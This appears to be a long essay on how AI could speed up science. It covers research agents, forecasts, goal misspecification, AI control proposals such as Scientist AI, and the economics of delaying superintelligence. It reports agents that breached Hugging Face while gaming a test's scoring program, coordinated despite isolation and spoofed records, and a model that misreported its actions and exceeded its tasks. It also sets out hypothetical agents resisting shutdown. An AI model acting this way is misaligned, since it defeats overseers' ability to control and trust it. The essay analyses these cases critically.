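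A field can also lose understanding when nobody has an illusion of understanding it. Narayanan and Kapoor retell an example from the mathematician William Thurston. As a young man, he proved the main theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. His papers were hard to follow, and other mathematicians saw little credit left to win, so they advised students to stay away. Decades later, Thurston thought few people still understood the field as well as its experts once had. AI could have the same effect in many fields at once. But Thurston's field declined because mathematicians get credit for new theorems and little for explaining old ones, which universities and journals could change.

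### AI agents with an open question

If AI could carry out whole research projects well, the objection about worthless papers would be much weaker. Kapoor and Narayanan helped to test this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026). Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how a model that analyses tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it was trained on.

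For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. But the study's researchers gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' own, but gave up on them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their money for running the model.

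The agents had also received good advice. AI reviewers, including copies of the agents' own model, found many of the same faults as the human authors, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their claims. These results could mean that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use its judgements to train better agents. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. Kirgis and colleagues could test for this by giving the same reviewers the human authors' own papers.

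The study covered only two projects. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves in their own way. The study also did not test how well a person would have done in six days, whereas the original authors had spent months. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults, so they were not unique to Claude, but several stronger models have come out since. The results fit Harlow's remark that most of his work in physics is figuring out what to do. They also show why a count of papers is a poor measure, since both projects would have counted as successes if the agents had posted the papers online.

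### Forecasts and how they turned out

People have long predicted AI's effect on science, and they have erred in both directions. Good guessed that an explosive development in science would come in 1978, which was far too early. Recent forecasts about mathematics have mostly been too cautious.

The largest regular survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. It includes more than 330 experts and 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The experts gave AI a 20 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040, as reported in Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The Clay Institute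 offers a million dollars for each of these problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped to prove that hypothesis about a year after the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's first results.

Events with a 20 per cent chance happen one time in five, so one event cannot prove that forecast wrong, but someone who had said 60 per cent deserves three times as much credit. A second forecast missed in the same direction. Only 23 per cent of the experts expected AI to solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which maintains the set, said that its hardest part no longer challenged the best models.

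Whether a forecast proves right can also depend on how the question is worded. By November 2025, 230 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had put the chance of a yes to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) at 38 per cent. Another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The 17 people who answered it gave December 2035 as their middle estimate. The Riemann proof meets neither condition so far, so it can make the first group look too cautious without settling the second question.

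The Forecasting Research Institute also had trouble with wording and revised its report, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. For one question, experts had predicted how their panel would later judge the speed of AI progress, but the institute reported their answers as the probabilities of slow or rapid progress. An expert who was certain progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to disagree, would have seemed to give faster progress a 25 per cent chance. The critic titotal published a detailed explanation of the error.

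Twelve of the researchers who worked with Kirgis made forecasts before seeing the results of the agents' projects. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which did not happen. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent, and neither paper came close. Like the LEAP experts, they underestimated what AI could do on well-defined tasks, but most correctly expected it to lack judgement.

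Economists' forecasts will take longer to test. In 2024 Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise productivity in the US economy by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Agrawal and colleagues note that he left out revolutionary changes in how people do science because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within the decade. They disagree and argue that AI is already changing how scientists search for ideas and designs. The proofs of 2026 support their view in mathematics, but a theorem about prime numbers has no measurable effect on economic output.

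Even a large effect on useful research could take years to show. Blekhman compares the current promises with the "productivity paradox" of the 1970s and 1980s, when computers spread through US businesses but productivity grew slowly until about 1995. If AI in science follows a similar course, a speed-up may not appear in economic statistics until well into the 2030s.

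## Arguments and incidents: how the gains depend on what the systems pursue

A superintelligence could bring a century of progress in a decade only if it worked on the problems people gave it, in the way they meant. A developer who rewards an AI for a test score may get a higher score without any gain in knowledge, much like a university that counts papers. Philosophers have long disputed whether great intelligence makes a system likely to do what people mean, and incidents in 2026 have added evidence about present systems.

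### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A system could use that skill to cure diseases or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity.

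Some philosophers object that there are objective moral truths, and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. On this view, a superintelligence would discover how to behave well, much as it would discover laws of physics. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability people need to grasp moral truths. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and pursues whatever reward its designer specifies. Nobody can build AIXI, so he also argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals.

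These replies are convincing about what is possible, but developers don't pick goals at random. Bostrom acknowledges that his thesis doesn't cover how easy it would be to give a system a particular goal. He suspects that a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would be easier to build in than concern for human welfare.

His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

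Suppose developers tell a superintelligent agent only to find the correct theory of quantum gravity. It finds a candidate and is 99 per cent sure that it is correct. If each further round of checking halves the remaining doubt, ten rounds reduce it from 1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. A physicist would eventually stop because the checks use money and electricity that other people need. The agent's goal gives no weight to those needs, so it has a reason to keep acquiring computers and detectors, and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and could go on checking for ever that it has made exactly 32.

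An agent told only to cure Alzheimer's disease could harm patients. Trials are slow partly because people must agree to take part, so an agent that cared only about an early cure would have a reason to experiment on people without their consent. An agent told to reduce the number of recorded cases to zero could succeed by stopping doctors from diagnosing the disease. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure goal misspecification and compares it to obeying the letter of a law but not its spirit.

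Instrumental convergence has exceptions. An agent that wanted only a cure would have no reason to resist being replaced by a better system with the same goal, though it would have a reason to resist having its goal changed. An agent that needed people to build its laboratories would have a reason to stay on good terms with them, but only until it could build the laboratories itself. Developers could ask for the best answer available within a week on specified computers, which would remove much of the reason to seize more computers. That would work only if the system learned to respect those limits.

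### When a score replaces the goal

Developers cannot directly write a goal into a modern AI system. They train it by rewarding results they can measure, so it may learn to pursue a proxy objective instead of what they want.

Suppose a developer has an AI agent build a virtual cell. A certain knockdown changes the activity of 30 genes out of 20,000, and the benchmark score is the share of those 30 that the model identifies. One model lists 40 genes, of which 20 are right, and scores 67 per cent. Another lists the same 600 genes for every knockdown, because they react to almost any disturbance. Its list includes 27 of the 30, so it scores 90 per cent, although fewer than one in twenty of the listed genes is right and the list gives no information about the particular gene that the researchers turned down. An agent rewarded for the score would submit the second model, leaving the developer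 with a worse virtual cell.

The developer could fix this by multiplying the score by the share of the list that is right. The first model would then get 0.33 and the second 0.04. But the agent might next find that cells prepared on the same day share small effects of how they were handled. If the test used cells from the same days as the training data, a model that recognised those effects could score well and then fail on cells from any other laboratory. Keeping the answers secret does not prevent every problem of this kind. Teams in the Arc Institute's blind contest still gained points by exaggerating their predictions.

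More capable systems can make the problem worse because they search through more options. Suppose one possible model in 5,000 exploits a flaw that gives it the top score, while the others are scored accurately. A developer who tries 50 models and keeps the one with the highest score has a 1 per cent chance of keeping one that exploits the flaw, while a developer who tries 50,000 is almost certain to. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

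The damage a proxy does depends on the field. In mathematics, Lean checks a proof of a statement that people chose in advance, so the reward and the goal are almost the same. In cell biology they can differ, but a new experiment will usually expose the difference. A developer who wanted a theory of quantum gravity would have no decisive experiment on which to base the reward. If they rewarded physicists' approval instead, the AI could learn to persuade physicists whether or not its theory was right.

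A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is right in every training case. If every model that scored well in training also predicted cells well, nobody could tell from the results whether the agent was pursuing good predictions or high scores. Bengio and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where such a system behaves as intended in training but differently afterwards.

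### Agents that exceeded their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

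Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the results. The agents were pursuing a proxy objective on a large scale, since their effort went into the score rather than the skill it was meant to measure. Their behavior also resembles instrumental convergence, because an aim as narrow as understanding a score gave them a reason to enter another company's systems.

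The test called for hacking skills, so an agent trained for biology might behave differently. The agents' motive is also inferred, partly from records of their work, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Scientists who want to know how an AI reached a discovery will therefore need records that it cannot alter. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of misbehaviour. If training did reinforce it, developers might be able to train it away.

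In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

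The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Research needs that persistence. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up too soon on reasonable ideas, and a developer who trained them to persist might have trouble keeping them within their limits. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a system can become more capable and less obedient at the same time, though one model cannot establish a general rule.

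In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most powerful models until it had added safeguards. Such failures directly hold back science, because researchers cannot use a model that its developer considers too risky to run or release. OpenAI has since released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

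### An AI that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, thinks people can get most of the scientific benefit without building agents. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. They argue that agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world, and they aim to keep only the intelligence.

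The system would learn to treat "a paper claims that this gene causes the disease" as a fact about the paper, and "this gene causes the disease" as a hypothesis with some probability. It could then learn from what people have written without copying their mistakes or their aims. Its developers would never reward it for what happens after people read its answers, because it might then learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. For example, if it forecast that a drug would fail and the company therefore abandoned the drug, the forecast would look correct.

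A Scientist AI could still help to design experiments. It would estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce the uncertainty about the theories, and suggest the informative ones more often. Suppose it considers two theories about a gene equally likely. If an experiment had a 90 per cent chance of a positive result under one theory and a 10 per cent chance under the other, it would yield on average

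1 + 0.9 log<sub>2</sub>(0.9) + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub>(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits,

or about half of the one bit needed to settle the matter. People would then carry out the experiment, after another copy of the system had checked the proposal for danger.

A hidden goal might still arise inside such a system by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is very unlikely. They prove that, under stated conditions,

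probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training data equally well, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers only illustrate the formula, and the conclusion depends on *C* and *R* being small. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a predictor had to underrate a danger in 20 separate answers, and each error had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10<sup>−20</sup>. But the errors would not be independent if the predictor had a hidden goal. The argument then has to rely on *C*, which the researchers expect to be small because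 training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. That is plausible but untested. The paper also gives requirements for separating claims from facts, but not a finished method.

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio directs the research, presents the result as showing that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The argument has serious exceptions, since LawZero says it does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems built on the predictor. The 2025 paper also concedes that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened.

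### Separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that a superintelligence must resemble a single mind with goals. He suggests thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task. Agents would be one class of product among these services, not "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*). AlphaFold fits this picture well because it has transformed a field without pursuing goals in the world.

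In a laboratory organised this way, one service might propose gene knockdowns, another predict their effects and a third look for errors, with people deciding what to do with the results. No single service would need access to the whole plan, but the services would have to stay separate. OpenAI's agents were also meant to work separately, and they found a way to coordinate. A collection of simple predictors would probably be safer than those agents, which had a task to complete. But a program that passed results between the predictors and acted on them could still amount to an agent.

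### Why agents might do better research

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not settle for systems that only answer questions. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If a person's approval takes half of a process's time, faster AI can at most double the speed of the process, so competitors will be tempted to remove the person. The temptation grows with the number of systems. If a million copies of an AI each needed one minute of human review an hour, about 17,000 people would have to be reviewing at any moment.

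Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they choose their own data and experiments. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 doses that kills a cell, and knows that the highest one does. An agent that tests the middle dose, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, needs ten tests. Someone who had to choose all the tests in advance would need 1,023 to be sure of the answer. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument about ability is sound, but it leaves open whether the agent would stay within its limits.

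The advantage in the dose example comes from choosing each test based on the last result. A Scientist AI could make the same choices and have a person run the tests. Some of Gwern's other examples, such as a network that decides which part of an image to examine, involve no action outside the computer. Freedom to experiment is not enough either, since the agents in ARIA's invented worlds could test whatever they liked and still missed many of the laws.

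The tools themselves also create pressure towards agency. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, since it may be the most capable resource its owner has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, though its developers built it to be an agent from the start.

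### Which tasks need an agent

Human approval adds little delay when experiments are slow. If approving each experiment takes time *h* and running it takes time *e*, a series of experiments takes 1 + *h*/*e* times as long as it would without approval. A week's review before a year-long clinical trial adds about 2 per cent to the total time. Ten minutes' review before each one-second laser pulse would make the work take 601 times as long. In that case, people can approve a safe range of pulses in advance and let a narrow system choose within it.

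| Task | Does it need an agent? |
|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape or a cell's response | No. A system can answer the question and leave the next step to people. |
| Proving a theorem | An agent helps a great deal, but it needs access only to a proof checker and a library. |
| Developing a theory of quantum gravity | Probably not. An agent could speed up the calculations, but people still lack the measurements to test the theory. |
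| Choosing gene knockdowns or planning a clinical trial | No. A predictor can suggest the most informative option, and the experiment takes much longer than the approval. |
| Controlling fusion plasma or laser pulses | Yes, but a narrow controller with a fixed set of actions is enough. |
| Taking an open question through months of research | Yes, if people want it done with little supervision. |

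An agent would save people the most work on long, open-ended projects, but these are also the projects for which developers find it hardest to define a score that matches what they want. One compromise is to let an agent plan the project while a separate predictor estimates the risk of each action and blocks any above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues propose using a Scientist AI as the predictor, and say that more research is needed to learn whether this would work against an agent that hides its goals.

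## Human priorities: which problems get the effort, and in what order

Even an AI that did exactly what people asked would work only on the problems they gave it. Chips, laboratories and patients willing to join trials will stay limited for years, so somebody has to decide which problems come first.

### Who pays for research

Drug companies mostly choose diseases whose patients, or their insurers, can pay. In a 2013 paper in *The Lancet Global Health*, Belen Pedrique and colleagues counted 850 medicines and vaccines that regulators approved between 2000 and 2011. Only 37, about 4 per cent, were for neglected diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness, which made up about 11 per cent of the world's burden of disease.

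Sometimes patients go without a treatment that already exists. Eflornithine worked so well against late-stage sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease of rural Africa, that people called it the resurrection drug. Its maker stopped producing it in the 1990s because too few patients could pay. In 2000 US regulators approved the same compound in a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair, and in 2001, after a campaign by aid groups, the manufacturer agreed to make the medicine again. A superintelligence's discoveries could not have helped these patients, who needed someone to pay for the drug.

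By making research cheaper, AI could make drugs for poor patients profitable, but companies might still put other drugs first. Suppose one drug would earn $4 billion from patients in rich countries, and another would cure 20 million poor people who can pay $10 each. If each costs $1 billion to develop, the second loses $800 million. If AI cuts the cost to $100 million, the second makes a profit of $100 million, but the first makes $3.9 billion. A company that can run only one large trial will still choose the first. Governments can change that choice by promising to buy the second drug. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries.

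AI companies also have a strong reason to use their best systems on AI research, since a better model improves everything they sell. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The companies can argue that better AI will solve every later problem faster. If a cure takes five years of thinking and five of experiments, researchers who first wait a year for AI that thinks three times as fast will finish in about 7.7 years instead of ten. But if it takes one year of thinking and nine of experiments, waiting delays the cure by four months. The argument is therefore much stronger for mathematics, which needs few experiments, than for most of medicine.

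### The Genesis Mission

The largest public attempt to direct AI towards science is probably the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The US Department of Energy, which runs large laboratories for physics and energy research, committed more than $320 million in December, according to GovConWire. The department's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) invited teams to work on more than 20 national challenges. In July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) announced that more than 15 agencies would take part. They will contribute datasets and research facilities as well as awards, so researchers may not receive all of the $5 billion as grants.

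One of the Genesis Mission's challenges is to unify physics. The American Institute of Physics reports that the awards include research that combines computing and high-energy physics. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State leads seven projects and contributes to 30 more, some of them in nuclear and high-energy physics (*Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects*, 2026). The larger awards are worth $6 million to $15 million over three years (Mississippi State University, *Genesis Mission*). Such sums can pay for better simulations and faster analysis of existing data, but not for new measurements at much higher energies. The first stage of the next large collider proposed at CERN would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, several times the whole $5 billion, and even the collider's later stages would remain far below the Planck energy.

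The programme has had little time to produce results. Darío Gil, who heads it, told a congressional committee that the department had built ways for supercomputers to run experiments on their own and refine them, according to AIP. He also described AI-assisted projects still in progress. These claims, which he made to politicians who oversee the programme, describe tools more than discoveries.

Public funding reflects the priorities of the agency that provides it. The Energy Department's biology awards aim partly to speed up production of biofuels and other bioproducts (Department of Energy, *2026 Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026), and teams applying for the larger grants must include a company. Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that the Genesis challenges also cover permits and the department's own operations. These priorities are reasonable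 for an energy department, but research on sleeping sickness would need another funder.

### Protective technologies first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the policy of trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. A 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea and described three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the dangerous technology safer, as a program that screens orders does for DNA synthesis. It can defend people, as a mask does against a virus. Or it can replace the dangerous technology, as solar panels replace coal.

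The order of discoveries matters because people are exposed to a danger until the protection arrives. Suppose a new kind of attack becomes possible in five years and a defence in eight, and each year in between carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 6 per cent. If AI made everything ten times faster, the gap would shrink from three years to less than four months, and the risk to 0.6 per cent. But an attack may need only a design, while a defence needs factories and installation. If AI brought the attack forward to six months from now and the defence only to seven years, the gap would grow to six and a half years and the risk to about 12 per cent. Faster science could therefore cut such a risk to a tenth or double it, depending on which bottlenecks remain.

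Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of the policy defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In a 2023 essay he proposed building technologies that favour defence without concentrating power. His examples included cleaner indoor air, secure software and systems that let readers correct false claims. In 2025 he also proposed that governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if danger seemed close.

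In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought apply the idea to AI itself. They propose developing some AI tools sooner, including those that help people forecast and judge arguments, reach and verify agreements, or work directly on particular risks, for example by automating safety research. Developers could collect training data for these tools early, reserve computing power for them, or design them so that officials can use them immediately. Having the tools even a few months earlier could help if dangerous abilities were arriving quickly.

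For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, its staff may use the model for safety and security research but not to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

### Can people tell which discoveries protect?

The main objection to all these proposals is that nobody can reliably predict how research will be used. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that number theory and relativity had no use in war and were unlikely to have one for many years. Physicists built an atomic bomb within five years, and armies now use number theory to encrypt their messages. In AI safety, researchers who wanted AI to follow human wishes helped to develop a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Companies then used the method to turn language models into popular chatbots,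 which brought far more money into the race for powerful AI. People still disagree about whether the method has made the world safer.

The objection is stronger when mistakes do more harm. Suppose experts pick 100 projects they expect to protect people and are right about 70. If each of the other 30 does three times as much harm as a protective project does good, the net harm equals the good done by 20 protective projects. Choosing 100 projects at random from an equal mix of protective and dangerous ones would do five times as much net harm, but funding nothing would be better than either.

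The benefits and dangers of research are easier to judge when it is close to being used. Nobody can say what a theorem about prime numbers will lead to, but work on cleaning the air in schools is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Differential development is therefore a better guide to which applications to build first than to which basic science to pursue. It also helps little in deciding when to build a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would speed up both protective and dangerous research.

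### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent all these deaths from the day it started work, each year of delay would mean 62 million more deaths. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, a 0.75 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts to the same number of deaths on average. By this measure, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

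Both parts of the comparison are too simple. New treatments need trials and factories, so a superintelligence might prevent only a tenth of the deaths in its first years. A year's delay would then have to lower the risk by only 0.075 percentage points to be worthwhile. The count also leaves out people who would be born later.

### Jones's model

Charles Jones weighs the risk of human extinction against higher incomes and longer lives in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that a journal published in revised form as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. He stresses that he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

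An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, judging by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption. Society should run the AI as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10 ÷ 1, or 10. The left-hand side rises from 6 as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more. They should stop when it reaches 10.

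How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit. With a *γ* of 1, the left-hand side is 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a *γ* of 2, the left-hand side is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the right-hand side is only 5, so the average American should never start.

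Poorer people would accept more risk. With a *γ* of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. At the same 2 per cent yearly risk, that person would want to run the AI for about five years and accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Jones notes that rich and cautious people would be much less willing to take such risks, so the right level of risk depends on whose preferences count.

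His second model adds longer lives and treats the danger as a single risk when people start to use the AI. With a *γ* of 2, the total value of the future is

7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.01 + *m* + *g*).

Here *m* is the yearly death rate and *g* is economic growth. The 0.01 reflects how much less people care about later years, after allowing for births. Without AI, *m* is 1 per cent and *g* is 2 per cent, so the value is 325. Growth of 10 per cent raises the value only to 342, so society should accept a risk of at most 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the value rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 per cent.

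| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth, same life expectancy | 10% growth, life expectancy doubled | Unlimited consumption, same life expectancy | Unlimited consumption, life expectancy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If wellbeing has an upper limit, longer life justifies taking a large risk with superintelligence, but even unlimited consumption justifies only a small one. The case for taking a large risk therefore rests mainly on medical benefits, and it depends on forecasts for biology that trials and virtual cells have not yet confirmed.

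The model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that this premise is disputable, and many people think extinction is worse. The model also leaves out the chance that delay makes AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds this possibility. After correcting a mistake in the code in 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

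### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses at least a hundred trillion possible human lives. He still concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible, whoever lives them, should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He added that people who care only about those already alive would have to balance safety against speed.

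Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up that second view. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

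that is, at any risk below 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Both figures compare an immediate launch with never launching at all, so they do not show that a launch at 90 per cent risk would be better than waiting for a safer one.

A simple example shows how much the two views differ on waiting. Suppose an immediate launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, safety research removes 30 per cent of the remaining risk each year, and an average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year. That person's chance of living to see a successful launch is 80 per cent if developers launch immediately, peaks at 86 per cent if they wait three years, and then falls. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and put the risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1 per cent a year, would wait about twelve years. If the initial risk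 were 5 per cent, the average person should want an immediate launch.

Bostrom's own models are more detailed, but in most of them the best wait is also less than ten years. In many, the best plan is to reach the ability to build superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, because researchers learn most about safety from the actual system. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Everyone would have less reason to hurry if medicine were about to extend lives greatly without superintelligence, so medical success with today's AI would weaken the case for haste.

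*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) does not retract the earlier paper. In a preface posted on a discussion forum, Bostrom explains that he left out the view based on humanity's long-term survival because of length. He also appears to have told a reader that he would not argue that the view he adopted is the correct one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances.

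### Calls to slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. They fear that people could lose their jobs, their freedoms and control of AI, and that humanity could go extinct. They accept that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, and their proposed ban would still allow programs like AlphaFold.

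In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wants AI development to slow down but not be banned. He still expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argues that an extra year or two would be useful now, though it would not have been in 2023, because present models are capable enough for researchers to see what goes wrong.

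Under Amodei's three-step plan, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreements with rivals such as China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he proposes that US law also impose a speed limit. According to Mynavi News, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. This would hardly matter if each generation took a year, but if AI learned to design its successor in a week, a 90-day wait would still limit companies to about four generations a year. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

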